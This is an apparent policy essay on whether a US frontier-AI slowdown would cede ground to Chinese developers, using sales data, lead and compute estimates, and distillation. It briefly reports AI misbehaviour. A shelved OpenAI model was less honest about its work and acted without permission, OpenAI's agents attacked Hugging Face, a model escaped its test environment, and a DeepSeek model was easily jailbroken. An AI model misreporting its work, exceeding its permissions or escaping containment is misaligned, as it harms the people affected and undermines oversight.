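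The customers who would miss the improvements pay for the most capable coding and agent models. In late November they had no equally capable Chinese model to switch to, so few would be likely to leave in the first weeks of a pause. More would leave if a Chinese developer matched the paused American models, and this would happen sooner for tasks like Harvey's, where specialized training can make up for a weaker starting model. Leakage in this part of the market would therefore start low and rise as the pause went on.

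American developers could lose customers to Chinese developers sooner abroad than in the United States, at least among customers who already doubt American suppliers. Very few U.S. government buyers would switch.

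## Are American AI labs racing each other or China?

American labs mostly race one another, judging by whose actions change their decisions. Sales figures alone don't settle the question, because a lab could lose few customers to Chinese developers and still be hurrying because of China. But the labs' launches, hiring and fundraising respond mainly to other American companies. Chinese competition has had a clearer effect on prices and on the release of open-weight models. The labs talk about China most when they want something from a government.

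### Release dates

Labs often time announcements to compete with one another's. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released new coding models on the same day. Such timing is little evidence of the pace of development, because a company can move a launch by a day for publicity without cutting any safety work.

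OpenAI's "code red" is stronger evidence. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many benchmarks, Altman told staff to put off advertising and other projects and concentrate on ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out within two weeks. An OpenAI executive said the model had been in preparation for months and the code red was not why it came out that week. Google's success clearly changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but it may not have changed the release date.

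In his second essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, but only between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. On Meserole's lower estimate of 4 to 6 months, it would use up about a third of the lead over China at most. A lab deciding whether to spend six more weeks on a model therefore has more reason to worry about its American rivals than its Chinese ones.

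### Staff, investors and customers

The labs also compete for the same researchers. In 2025 Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses. Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI that year and became chief scientist of Meta's new AI lab. Chinese companies recruit from American labs too. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI.

Competition for staff doesn't always make labs less careful. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits want.

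Investors add to the pressure because they can compare Anthropic and OpenAI directly, so slower growth at one makes it harder for that company to raise money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which plans its own offering, was meanwhile struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) remarks that Amodei was very concerned about AI's dangers but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's offering.

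Business customers can easily switch between American labs because many already pay more than one. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8% of the businesses using Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while only 56.8% paid for any AI. So at least 28.6% of the businesses paid both labs, which is about 70% of OpenAI's customers in this group. These companies can move work from one lab to the other without signing a new contract.

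In its annual report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft listed Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as competitors for its AI services, along with open-source products, but no Chinese developer. This was before DeepSeek became famous, so the list is better evidence about 2024 than about 2026.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some labs' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

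In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that commitments by one company made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

Neither company limited this reasoning to American competitors. A careless release by DeepSeek could trigger OpenAI's clause as easily as one by SpaceXAI. The policies are good evidence that a rival's carelessness can lower a lab's standards, but they don't show which rivals the labs had in mind.

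Amodei has described the same pressure in ordinary sales. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers. Rivals that signed an agreement on common safeguards could no longer make that sales pitch.

### Where Chinese competition changed decisions

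The best-known case is R1, an open-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025, at a small fraction of the price of OpenAI's comparable model. A week later Altman called R1 impressive and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. On January 31 OpenAI released o3-mini and let free ChatGPT users try a reasoning model for the first time. But OpenAI had already said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so DeepSeek may have influenced the free access more than the date.

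R1 also seems to have changed OpenAI's view of open models. On the day OpenAI released o3-mini, Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about them. In August 2025 it released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month this autumn, and expects new entrants to speed up the decline. Cheap Chinese models probably contributed, but Kharazian doesn't estimate their effect. Among the new entrants, he expects SpaceXAI to put the most pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

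Concern about China can also lead a lab to give up money. Amodei listed turning away companies under Chinese control among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. The same concern can slow a lab down. Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to protect the model's weights from theft, presumably including theft by foreign governments.

### What the labs tell governments

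In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws and to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted works. It warned that if Chinese developers could use these works and American ones could not, the race would effectively be over. Granting these requests would have saved OpenAI trouble and money even if it had no Chinese competitors.

Labs that want something from this administration have good reason to mention China. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the administration championed deregulation to avoid stifling innovation in the race against China. The article also compares detailed proposals by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis for regulating AI. All three want the United States to set the terms for an oversight body with international reach, and none wants a broad crackdown.

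The labs may well be sincere about China. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-controlled companies suggests that Amodei means what he says about authoritarian states. But a company's statements to a government are weak evidence of what determines its launch dates, since it can believe in the contest with China and still focus day to day on OpenAI.

In his second essay, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

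### OpenAI's shelved model

If the commercial race is mostly domestic, a lab that holds back a model should lose business to other American labs. OpenAI's decision on September 28, 2026, to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra provides a test. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that it was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

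The share of Ramp's businesses that paid OpenAI did not change in October. Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points and SpaceXAI's by 2.2 points, to 6.3%. This is roughly consistent with American rivals winning customers that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

But businesses spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens in October than in September, and only 0.5% more on Anthropic's. Kharazian credits SpaceXAI's growth to its coding product and a popular consumer agent, and doesn't connect it with the model OpenAI held back. He reports no figures for Chinese vendors, and Ramp's data don't cover downloaded models. So the data don't show which rival, if any, gained customers because OpenAI held the model back.

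OpenAI's revenue did stall. Landymore, citing a Wall Street Journal report, puts it at an annualized $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, but that model came out in November, so it can't explain weak revenue in October.

The missing model might explain the October slowdown, but so might a slow market, since total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% that month. TickerTrends (2026), a data vendor, also dates the slowdown to early October, and estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by only 1.9% between October 2 and November 25. Its figures may be unreliable, because they end about $6 billion above the Journal's and the flat period begins just after an unexplained jump of nearly $5 billion in eight days.

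The test was also mild. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only on September 3 and kept selling it, so customers still had a recent model while they waited a month or two for a better one.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's pause in the general release of new frontier models is too recent to show whether it will lose Anthropic customers. Amodei announced the pause on November 30 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and Ramp's figures for November were not yet out in early December. Customers also have little reason to leave yet, since the separate delay in training does not affect the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

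*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have expected rivals to gain little from the delay. The rise could also have reflected rumors, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

An earlier pause is more informative. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, after building stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

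Anthropic kept winning business customers during those four months. In May it overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers, by 41% to 39% (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). It might have gained more with Mythos on sale, but the pause didn't drive its customers away.

OpenAI then grew faster than Anthropic among these businesses in the third quarter. Kharazian, whom Сизов quotes, thought developers increasingly preferred GPT-5.6 Sol and were put off by the price and data-retention rules of Anthropic's Fable 5. The change had little to do with the earlier pause, but it suggests that many American businesses unhappy with one American lab turn to another.

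### Why a six-week delay may cost only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) explains that the figure is so low mainly because Anthropic's research continues. Staff can still improve algorithms, run smaller experiments and train existing models further. They can presumably apply what they learn to the January run, which would then start late but from a better position.

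The estimate comes from a model of AI progress. The forecasters, who favor a much longer pause than Amodei does, think it slightly understates the delay. It counts only the delay from starting training later. Nolan reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, which could slow the company further.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could matter more. Lifland estimates that if the company kept the waiting period while AI automated its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Such a wait applies to every new model and keeps the company's best model out of the research that produces the next one.

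Even so, researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial", and commercially he may be right. If Anthropic's next model reaches customers six weeks late, OpenAI has six weeks to win them over. But the forecasters were estimating when AI becomes dangerous, and a late product launch hardly affects that if research continues. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would accept falling significantly behind its competitors. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training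 one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that all developers agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that labs could game the measure. Pachocki concedes that such a limit would not cover progress made outside pretraining, so the signatories could keep racing there.

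### A commercial race and a contest between states

In a commercial race, a lab cares mainly about its position relative to labs that sell to the same customers. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI all delayed their next models by three months, their ranking could stay the same, so an agreement among the four would remove much of the pressure to hurry. All four would have to join, because SpaceXAI's rapid growth suggests that it could take customers quickly if it stayed out.

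In a contest between states, the prize is military and political power. The US government cares about the gap between the best American and the best Chinese systems, whichever American company is ahead. The same three-month delay could leave the four companies level with one another and still cut the American lead over China by three months. The government could therefore object to a delay that every American lab wanted.

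Some of the strongest supporters of a pause accept this limit. Lifland and his colleagues want AI research to stop as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would want American labs to resume work as slowly as possible without losing.

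## Would an agreed slowdown let Chinese developers catch up?

A halt in American AI research would probably let Chinese developers close part of the gap, and a long enough halt would let them close all of it. A delay in releasing finished models would narrow the gap much less. The free-rider objection is harder to answer here than it is for sales, because it concerns what each country can build, so replying that American labs mostly race one another isn't enough.

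### How long is the lead?

Estimates from 2026 run from about two months to about a year, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the newest estimates of the lag. It uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. By this measure, Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so an estimate made in launch week will look short. At their own launches, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

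The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a much longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI puts all the models on one scale by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks.

On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind, but it did much worse on some others. On a private test of rewriting programs in a different language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look bad.

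In the fall, the size of the gap again depended on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in scores at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October. Artificial Analysis then made its main index harder, with more private tests and more real software engineering. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one, according to 祁's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026). Chinese models seem to be closest to American ones on familiar public tests and furthest behind on long, difficult tasks. The percentage gaps don't convert directly into how many months behind Chinese developers are.

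Other estimates are both higher and lower. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI shared in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened export controls. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested in July that Kimi K3 might have erased the 6-to-12-month lead that American officials had counted on. But K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Amodei still used 6 to 12 months as an upper range in November. For models already on sale, a gap of three to eight months is a reasonable guess.

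The lead inside the labs may be longer than the lead between public models. A comparison of public models left out Anthropic's first Mythos-class models for the four months before their general release. Chinese labs may also hold models back, which would shorten the lead.

### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI examined one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the chips inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips filled the buildings.

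They estimated the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top is only about 12% of Colossus 2.

Horinger alone doesn't represent all of China's capacity, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. They estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and that all of them together would provide about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

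The gap between the largest sites will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Huawei's Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If both trends hold, Horinger will have about 3% of the largest site's capacity by early 2028.

China's main shortage is in chips, not buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all data centers, including those that do no AI work, at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic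 supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

An agreement to pause training could still let American companies buy chips and build data centers. Their hardware lead over Chinese developers could therefore grow, and signatories could resume training with more computing power than they had when they stopped.

Evidence suggests that China is becoming less dependent on American chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering customers' questions is easier than training a frontier model, but it takes a great deal of computing power, and DeepSeek can train models on any Nvidia chips it no longer needs for customers.

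Training on Chinese chips has also begun, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. But the software for these chips is unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Supply is also tight, and Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

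Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from before most of these developments, estimated that America had about a tenfold advantage in computing power, which gave it a lead of one to two years. Chinese models are only months behind, so their developers have done better than expected from their hardware. This is partly due to good engineering and partly due to American hardware. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which current controls do not cover. The rest is due to what Chinese developers learn from American labs.

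### How followers learn from leaders

To distill a model, a developer sends it difficult questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen. The example comes from *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team short of computing power can pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times.

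On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

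Both sides have an interest in their answer. American officials want support for restrictions, and people close to Chinese labs would like credit for their engineering. The documents Reuters reviewed show that distillation has become ordinary industrial practice in China, but they don't settle the matter. Many of the examples concern smaller models with particular skills, and distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too much will end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

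Followers also learn from published research and from using the leaders' products. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning, but everyone could see that such a model was possible and roughly how well it worked. Chinese labs can also use American coding models as tools in their own research, which Anthropic lists as a separate way for them to catch up.

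American labs also use techniques that Chinese labs pioneered, and Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. So a halt in America would cut off some of the work Chinese labs learn from, but they could still learn from one another.

A Chinese lab that mostly copies could catch up with leading American labs if they paused, but would struggle to overtake them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a lab with little computing power to compete: it can improve algorithms and data faster than the leaders, replicate their innovations, or train on their models' output. Only the first gives it a real chance of overtaking them.

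### What a halt would cost

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that for pacing, what matters is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. A simple calculation shows why the division matters.

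Suppose Chinese developers normally advance as fast as American ones, so that the lead stays at *L* months. American labs then stop completely for *D* months. Let *d* be the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American work and stops with it. Chinese developers still make *D* × (1 − *d*) months of progress, so

lead left = *L* − *D* × (1 − *d*)

A 3-month halt would cut a 7-month lead to 4 months if *d* is 0, or to 5.5 months if *d* is 0.5. All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *d*, although *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, suggests measuring it.

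| Lead at the start | 3-month halt, *d* = 0 | 3-month halt, *d* = 0.5 | 12-month halt, *d* = 0 | 12-month halt, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 1.5 | 9 months behind | 3 months behind |
| 7 months | 4 | 5.5 | 5 months behind | 1 |
| 12 months | 9 | 10.5 | 0 | 6 |

A short halt seems unlikely to erase the American lead unless that lead is already near the bottom of the estimates. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for seems likely to erase it, at least if American labs stopped completely and China continued.

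A slowdown would shorten the American lead less than a stop of the same length. If American labs continue at a fraction *s* of their normal speed, they lose *D* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*) months of their lead. Three months at half speed, with *d* at 0.5, would reduce a 7-month lead to 6.25 months.

The formula treats *d* as constant, which is probably wrong. A Chinese lab still learning from models released last spring would not slow down at first if American labs stopped today. It would slow only as it ran out of public work to learn from. A three-month halt could therefore shorten the American lead by almost three months, even if most Chinese progress comes from copying. The essay's suggestion that slowing American models might also slow Chinese ones is more plausible for a long halt than for a short one.

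Gan's catch-up model has this feature. In it, closing a six-month gap takes 12 months, which corresponds to an average *d* of 0.5. These figures come from a scenario, so they are not evidence that 0.5 is right.

American labs could slow the copying by making existing models harder to distill, which would deny Chinese developers the backlog of uncopied work as well as new work. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly matters a great deal and is easier to fix than the other channels.

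### Delaying release but not research

If the signatories agree only to release their models later, their research continues and their internal lead stays the same or grows. During a release delay of *D* months, the American labs advance *D* months, while Chinese developers, without new American models to learn from, advance only *D* × (1 − *d*). The internal lead therefore goes from *L* to *L* + *D* × *d*. With the same illustrative numbers, a 7-month lead stays at 7 months if *d* is 0 and grows to 8.5 if *d* is 0.5.

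To outsiders, however, the American lead seems to shrink. The best American model on sale stays the same while Chinese models improve, so the public gap falls to 4 or 5.5 months, just as in a full halt. Customers and members of Congress may wrongly conclude that the United States is losing its lead.

*America First* relies on this difference when it suggests that American labs could slow the public frontier together and still keep their advantage, though it calls the idea speculation. The approach also requires good security. If spies can steal a model's weights, or researchers take what they know to another lab, Chinese developers can learn from an unreleased model.

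Holding back a model does not keep its abilities exclusive for long either. Zhipu roughly matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools within five months. By then Anthropic was selling models of the same class, and Zhipu may have learned from those or developed the ability independently.

A release delay preserves the lead over Chinese developers because it lets research continue, but that also limits its safety benefit. It gives power companies and banks time to repair their systems before a dangerous model becomes widely available. It does not slow an AI system that is helping to build its successor inside the lab. It also does not address harm that occurs without customer involvement, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

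### Spending the lead on safety

People who want to preserve the American lead in AI and people who want to use some of it to slow down often agree on why it is valuable. Anthropic wrote in May that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to require them. It wanted to extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months, mainly by enforcing chip controls and stopping distillation. But a lead makes AI safer only if labs use some of it to slow down, because a lab that is a year ahead gains no extra time for testing if it moves as fast as it would with a week's lead.

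Some safety work costs so little that it would barely shorten the American lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the disclosure and testing rules in recent American bills add about 1% to the cost of a training run, and perhaps 2% with later additions. A 2% increase would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, this would shorten the lead by three to six days. On the same assumptions, selling China enough advanced chips to cut the advantage to twofold would shorten it by 8 to 17 months. The comparison is a good reply to politicians who oppose testing rules because of China but support chip sales, but it does not show that a six-month halt would have little effect on the lead.

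Labs can also use the time to protect the US lead. Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to improve security. If better security prevents a theft that would have given a Chinese lab six months of progress, the delay will have protected more of the US lead than it gave up.

The case against using the lead to slow down rests partly on the concern that the labs catching up may be less careful. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results in 2025. Anthropic also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. If more careful labs stopped and a lab like these reached the frontier first, the halt could make a catastrophe more likely.

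It is less certain whether Chinese developers would use a halt to race for the most powerful AI. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. But a lab's aims may differ from its government's, and the government could change its own aims if it saw a chance to lead.

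A more serious worry is that a small lead could disappear very quickly once AI does much of the work of AI research. Suppose AI triples the speed of Chinese research during an American halt, and *d* is 0. A 7-month lead would then be gone in about ten weeks. If American labs got the same speedup first and didn't stop, three months of work would widen their lead from 7 months to 13, measured in progress at the old pace. So a lab that halts at that point gives up much more progress than it would in a halt of the same length at the old pace.

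Anthropic thinks this favors the United States, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers, and each improvement helps produce the next. 祁 suspects this compounding has already begun and helps explain why American models pulled ahead again in the second half of 2026. If they are right, the lead may grow on its own for a while, and labs could delay a slowdown until it is larger.

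It's unclear how soon they would have to choose. In Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said in September that the measurements OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. He thought the most striking one was that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on its coding agent every month. By December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were citing newer work by the AI Futures Project and METR as a sign that there might be less time than people had thought.

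Waiting for a larger lead is risky because the lead would come from American labs' AI improving itself, which Amodei wants speed limits to prevent. By the time the labs had a year's lead, they might have much less control over the systems they wanted to study.

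## Which terms of a safety agreement expose its signatories to foreign rivals?

Most of the terms American labs might agree on would give Chinese developers little or nothing. Labs that share incident reports or test each other's models spend some staff time, but foreign rivals don't gain the time those labs lose. Better security would even set Chinese developers back. The terms that could help them a lot are those that slow American research.

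On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent missed this difference when he rejected a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. His objection is a serious argument against a long training pause, but it hardly applies to a shared safety test.

### Nine terms compared

The table assumes that all the leading American labs sign and no Chinese developer does. Its entries on lost lead assume the worst case, in which Chinese progress doesn't depend on new American work. The last column matters because signatories who can drop a term quickly can limit the damage if they have misjudged China.

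| Term | Cost to signatories | Do customers notice? | What can outsiders take? | Quick to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and threats | Staff time | No | Nothing | Yes, except for what labs have already shared |
| Joint evaluations | Perhaps 1–2% of the cost of a training run | No | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Security standards for model weights | Money, and perhaps weeks of delay | Rarely | Nothing; they lose | Yes, but nobody can recover a stolen model |
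| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy | No | Little, unless someone leaks | Yes |
| Common refusal rules | Some sales | Yes, if refused | The refused users | Yes |
| Fixed testing period before release | About 30 days per model | Yes, if they are waiting for it | Some sales | Yes, the model is finished |
| Capability threshold that triggers a halt | Nothing, then as much as a pause | Only in a long halt | Nothing, then up to a month of lead per month | Only if the agreement says who lifts the halt |
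| Limits on automated AI research | Two weeks to a year, depending on the limit | Slowly | Part of the technical lead | The rule, but not the lost progress |
| Training pause | Up to a month of lead per month | Not at first | Much of the technical lead, then sales | No, the next model takes months |

In general, the terms near the bottom also carry the greatest antitrust risk.

### Security that costs outsiders something

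A security standard could set rules for who may copy a model's weights, how labs watch for theft, and how they identify accounts that are distilling a model. Meeting the standard can slow a lab down, since better security was one reason for Anthropic's six-week training delay.

Better security can make up for such a delay, as an example with invented numbers shows. If half of Chinese progress came from American work and better security blocked half of that, Chinese developers would advance at three quarters of their former speed, and the American lead would grow by about a week every month. Even if American research had stopped for six weeks, the labs would recover the lost time in about six months. If the delay set them back only two or three days, as Lifland estimates for Anthropic's, they would recover that time in under two weeks.

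However, a standard for model weights would block only some of the copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer say Chinese labs also benefit from researchers who return to China, training environments bought from American suppliers, and help from American models. Government measures matter too. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind amid export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

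The standard has to cover every leading lab, since rivals need only one unprotected model to copy. Customers wouldn't notice stronger security for model weights, but defenses against distillation could bother them. A startup that sends a million similar questions to test its own product can look much like a company collecting training data. If a lab cuts the startup off, it may switch to a Chinese model that it can run itself.

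### Reports, tests and evaluators

Sharing incident reports is the term that exposes signatories to foreign rivals the least. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, other labs could have checked their own systems for the same faults with a few days' work. A competitor outside the agreement would not get the report and might repeat the accident. A full account of how a model escaped its test environment also shows how to repeat the escape, so labs have to be careful with the details, but they can share the fix first.

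Joint evaluations burden signatories somewhat more. The 1–2% in the table is Astral Codex Ten's estimate for the rules in recent American bills. The burden of joint testing could be larger if every signatory had to approve the results before anyone released a model, because the slowest tester would then set everyone's schedule. Labs can avoid this if each decides independently how to act on the results.

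Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and Anthropic has since begun working with them. They slow a lab very little, but they expose it to foreign espionage. An evaluator who works inside four labs knows more than almost any employee of one, and would be a better target for a foreign intelligence service. The labs could use different evaluators at each company and hold them to the same security rules as their own researchers. With those precautions, requiring evaluators probably protects signatories more than it exposes them, since without evaluators they couldn't tell whether an American competitor was cheating.

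### Refusals and release dates

Common refusal rules would require every signatory to turn down the same dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a pathogen more contagious. The rules would also affect legitimate customers, including some biologists. These customers couldn't get around the rules by switching from Claude to ChatGPT, because all the American labs would follow them, but they could download a Chinese model.

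Labs should lose few sales by adopting refusal rules, since few customers make the requests these rules block. The loss of safety could be larger, because determined criminals are the users most likely to switch to a foreign model, and at least one DeepSeek model has proved easy to jailbreak. Refusal rules still stop people who lack the skill or patience to run another model. Labs can also relax the rules quickly, since they enforce many refusals with filters that run alongside the model and can be changed without retraining it.

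A fixed testing period delays sales but lets research continue. The executive order discussed earlier called for a voluntary 30-day government review before release, so 30 days is a realistic length. If every American model went on sale 30 days late, customers would still get new models as often as before. The public lead would shrink by 30 days once and not shrink further. The best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind on December 3 by Raschka's measure, so such a rule would have left a lead of 63 days. A lab that already spends three weeks testing a finished model would lose only another nine days.

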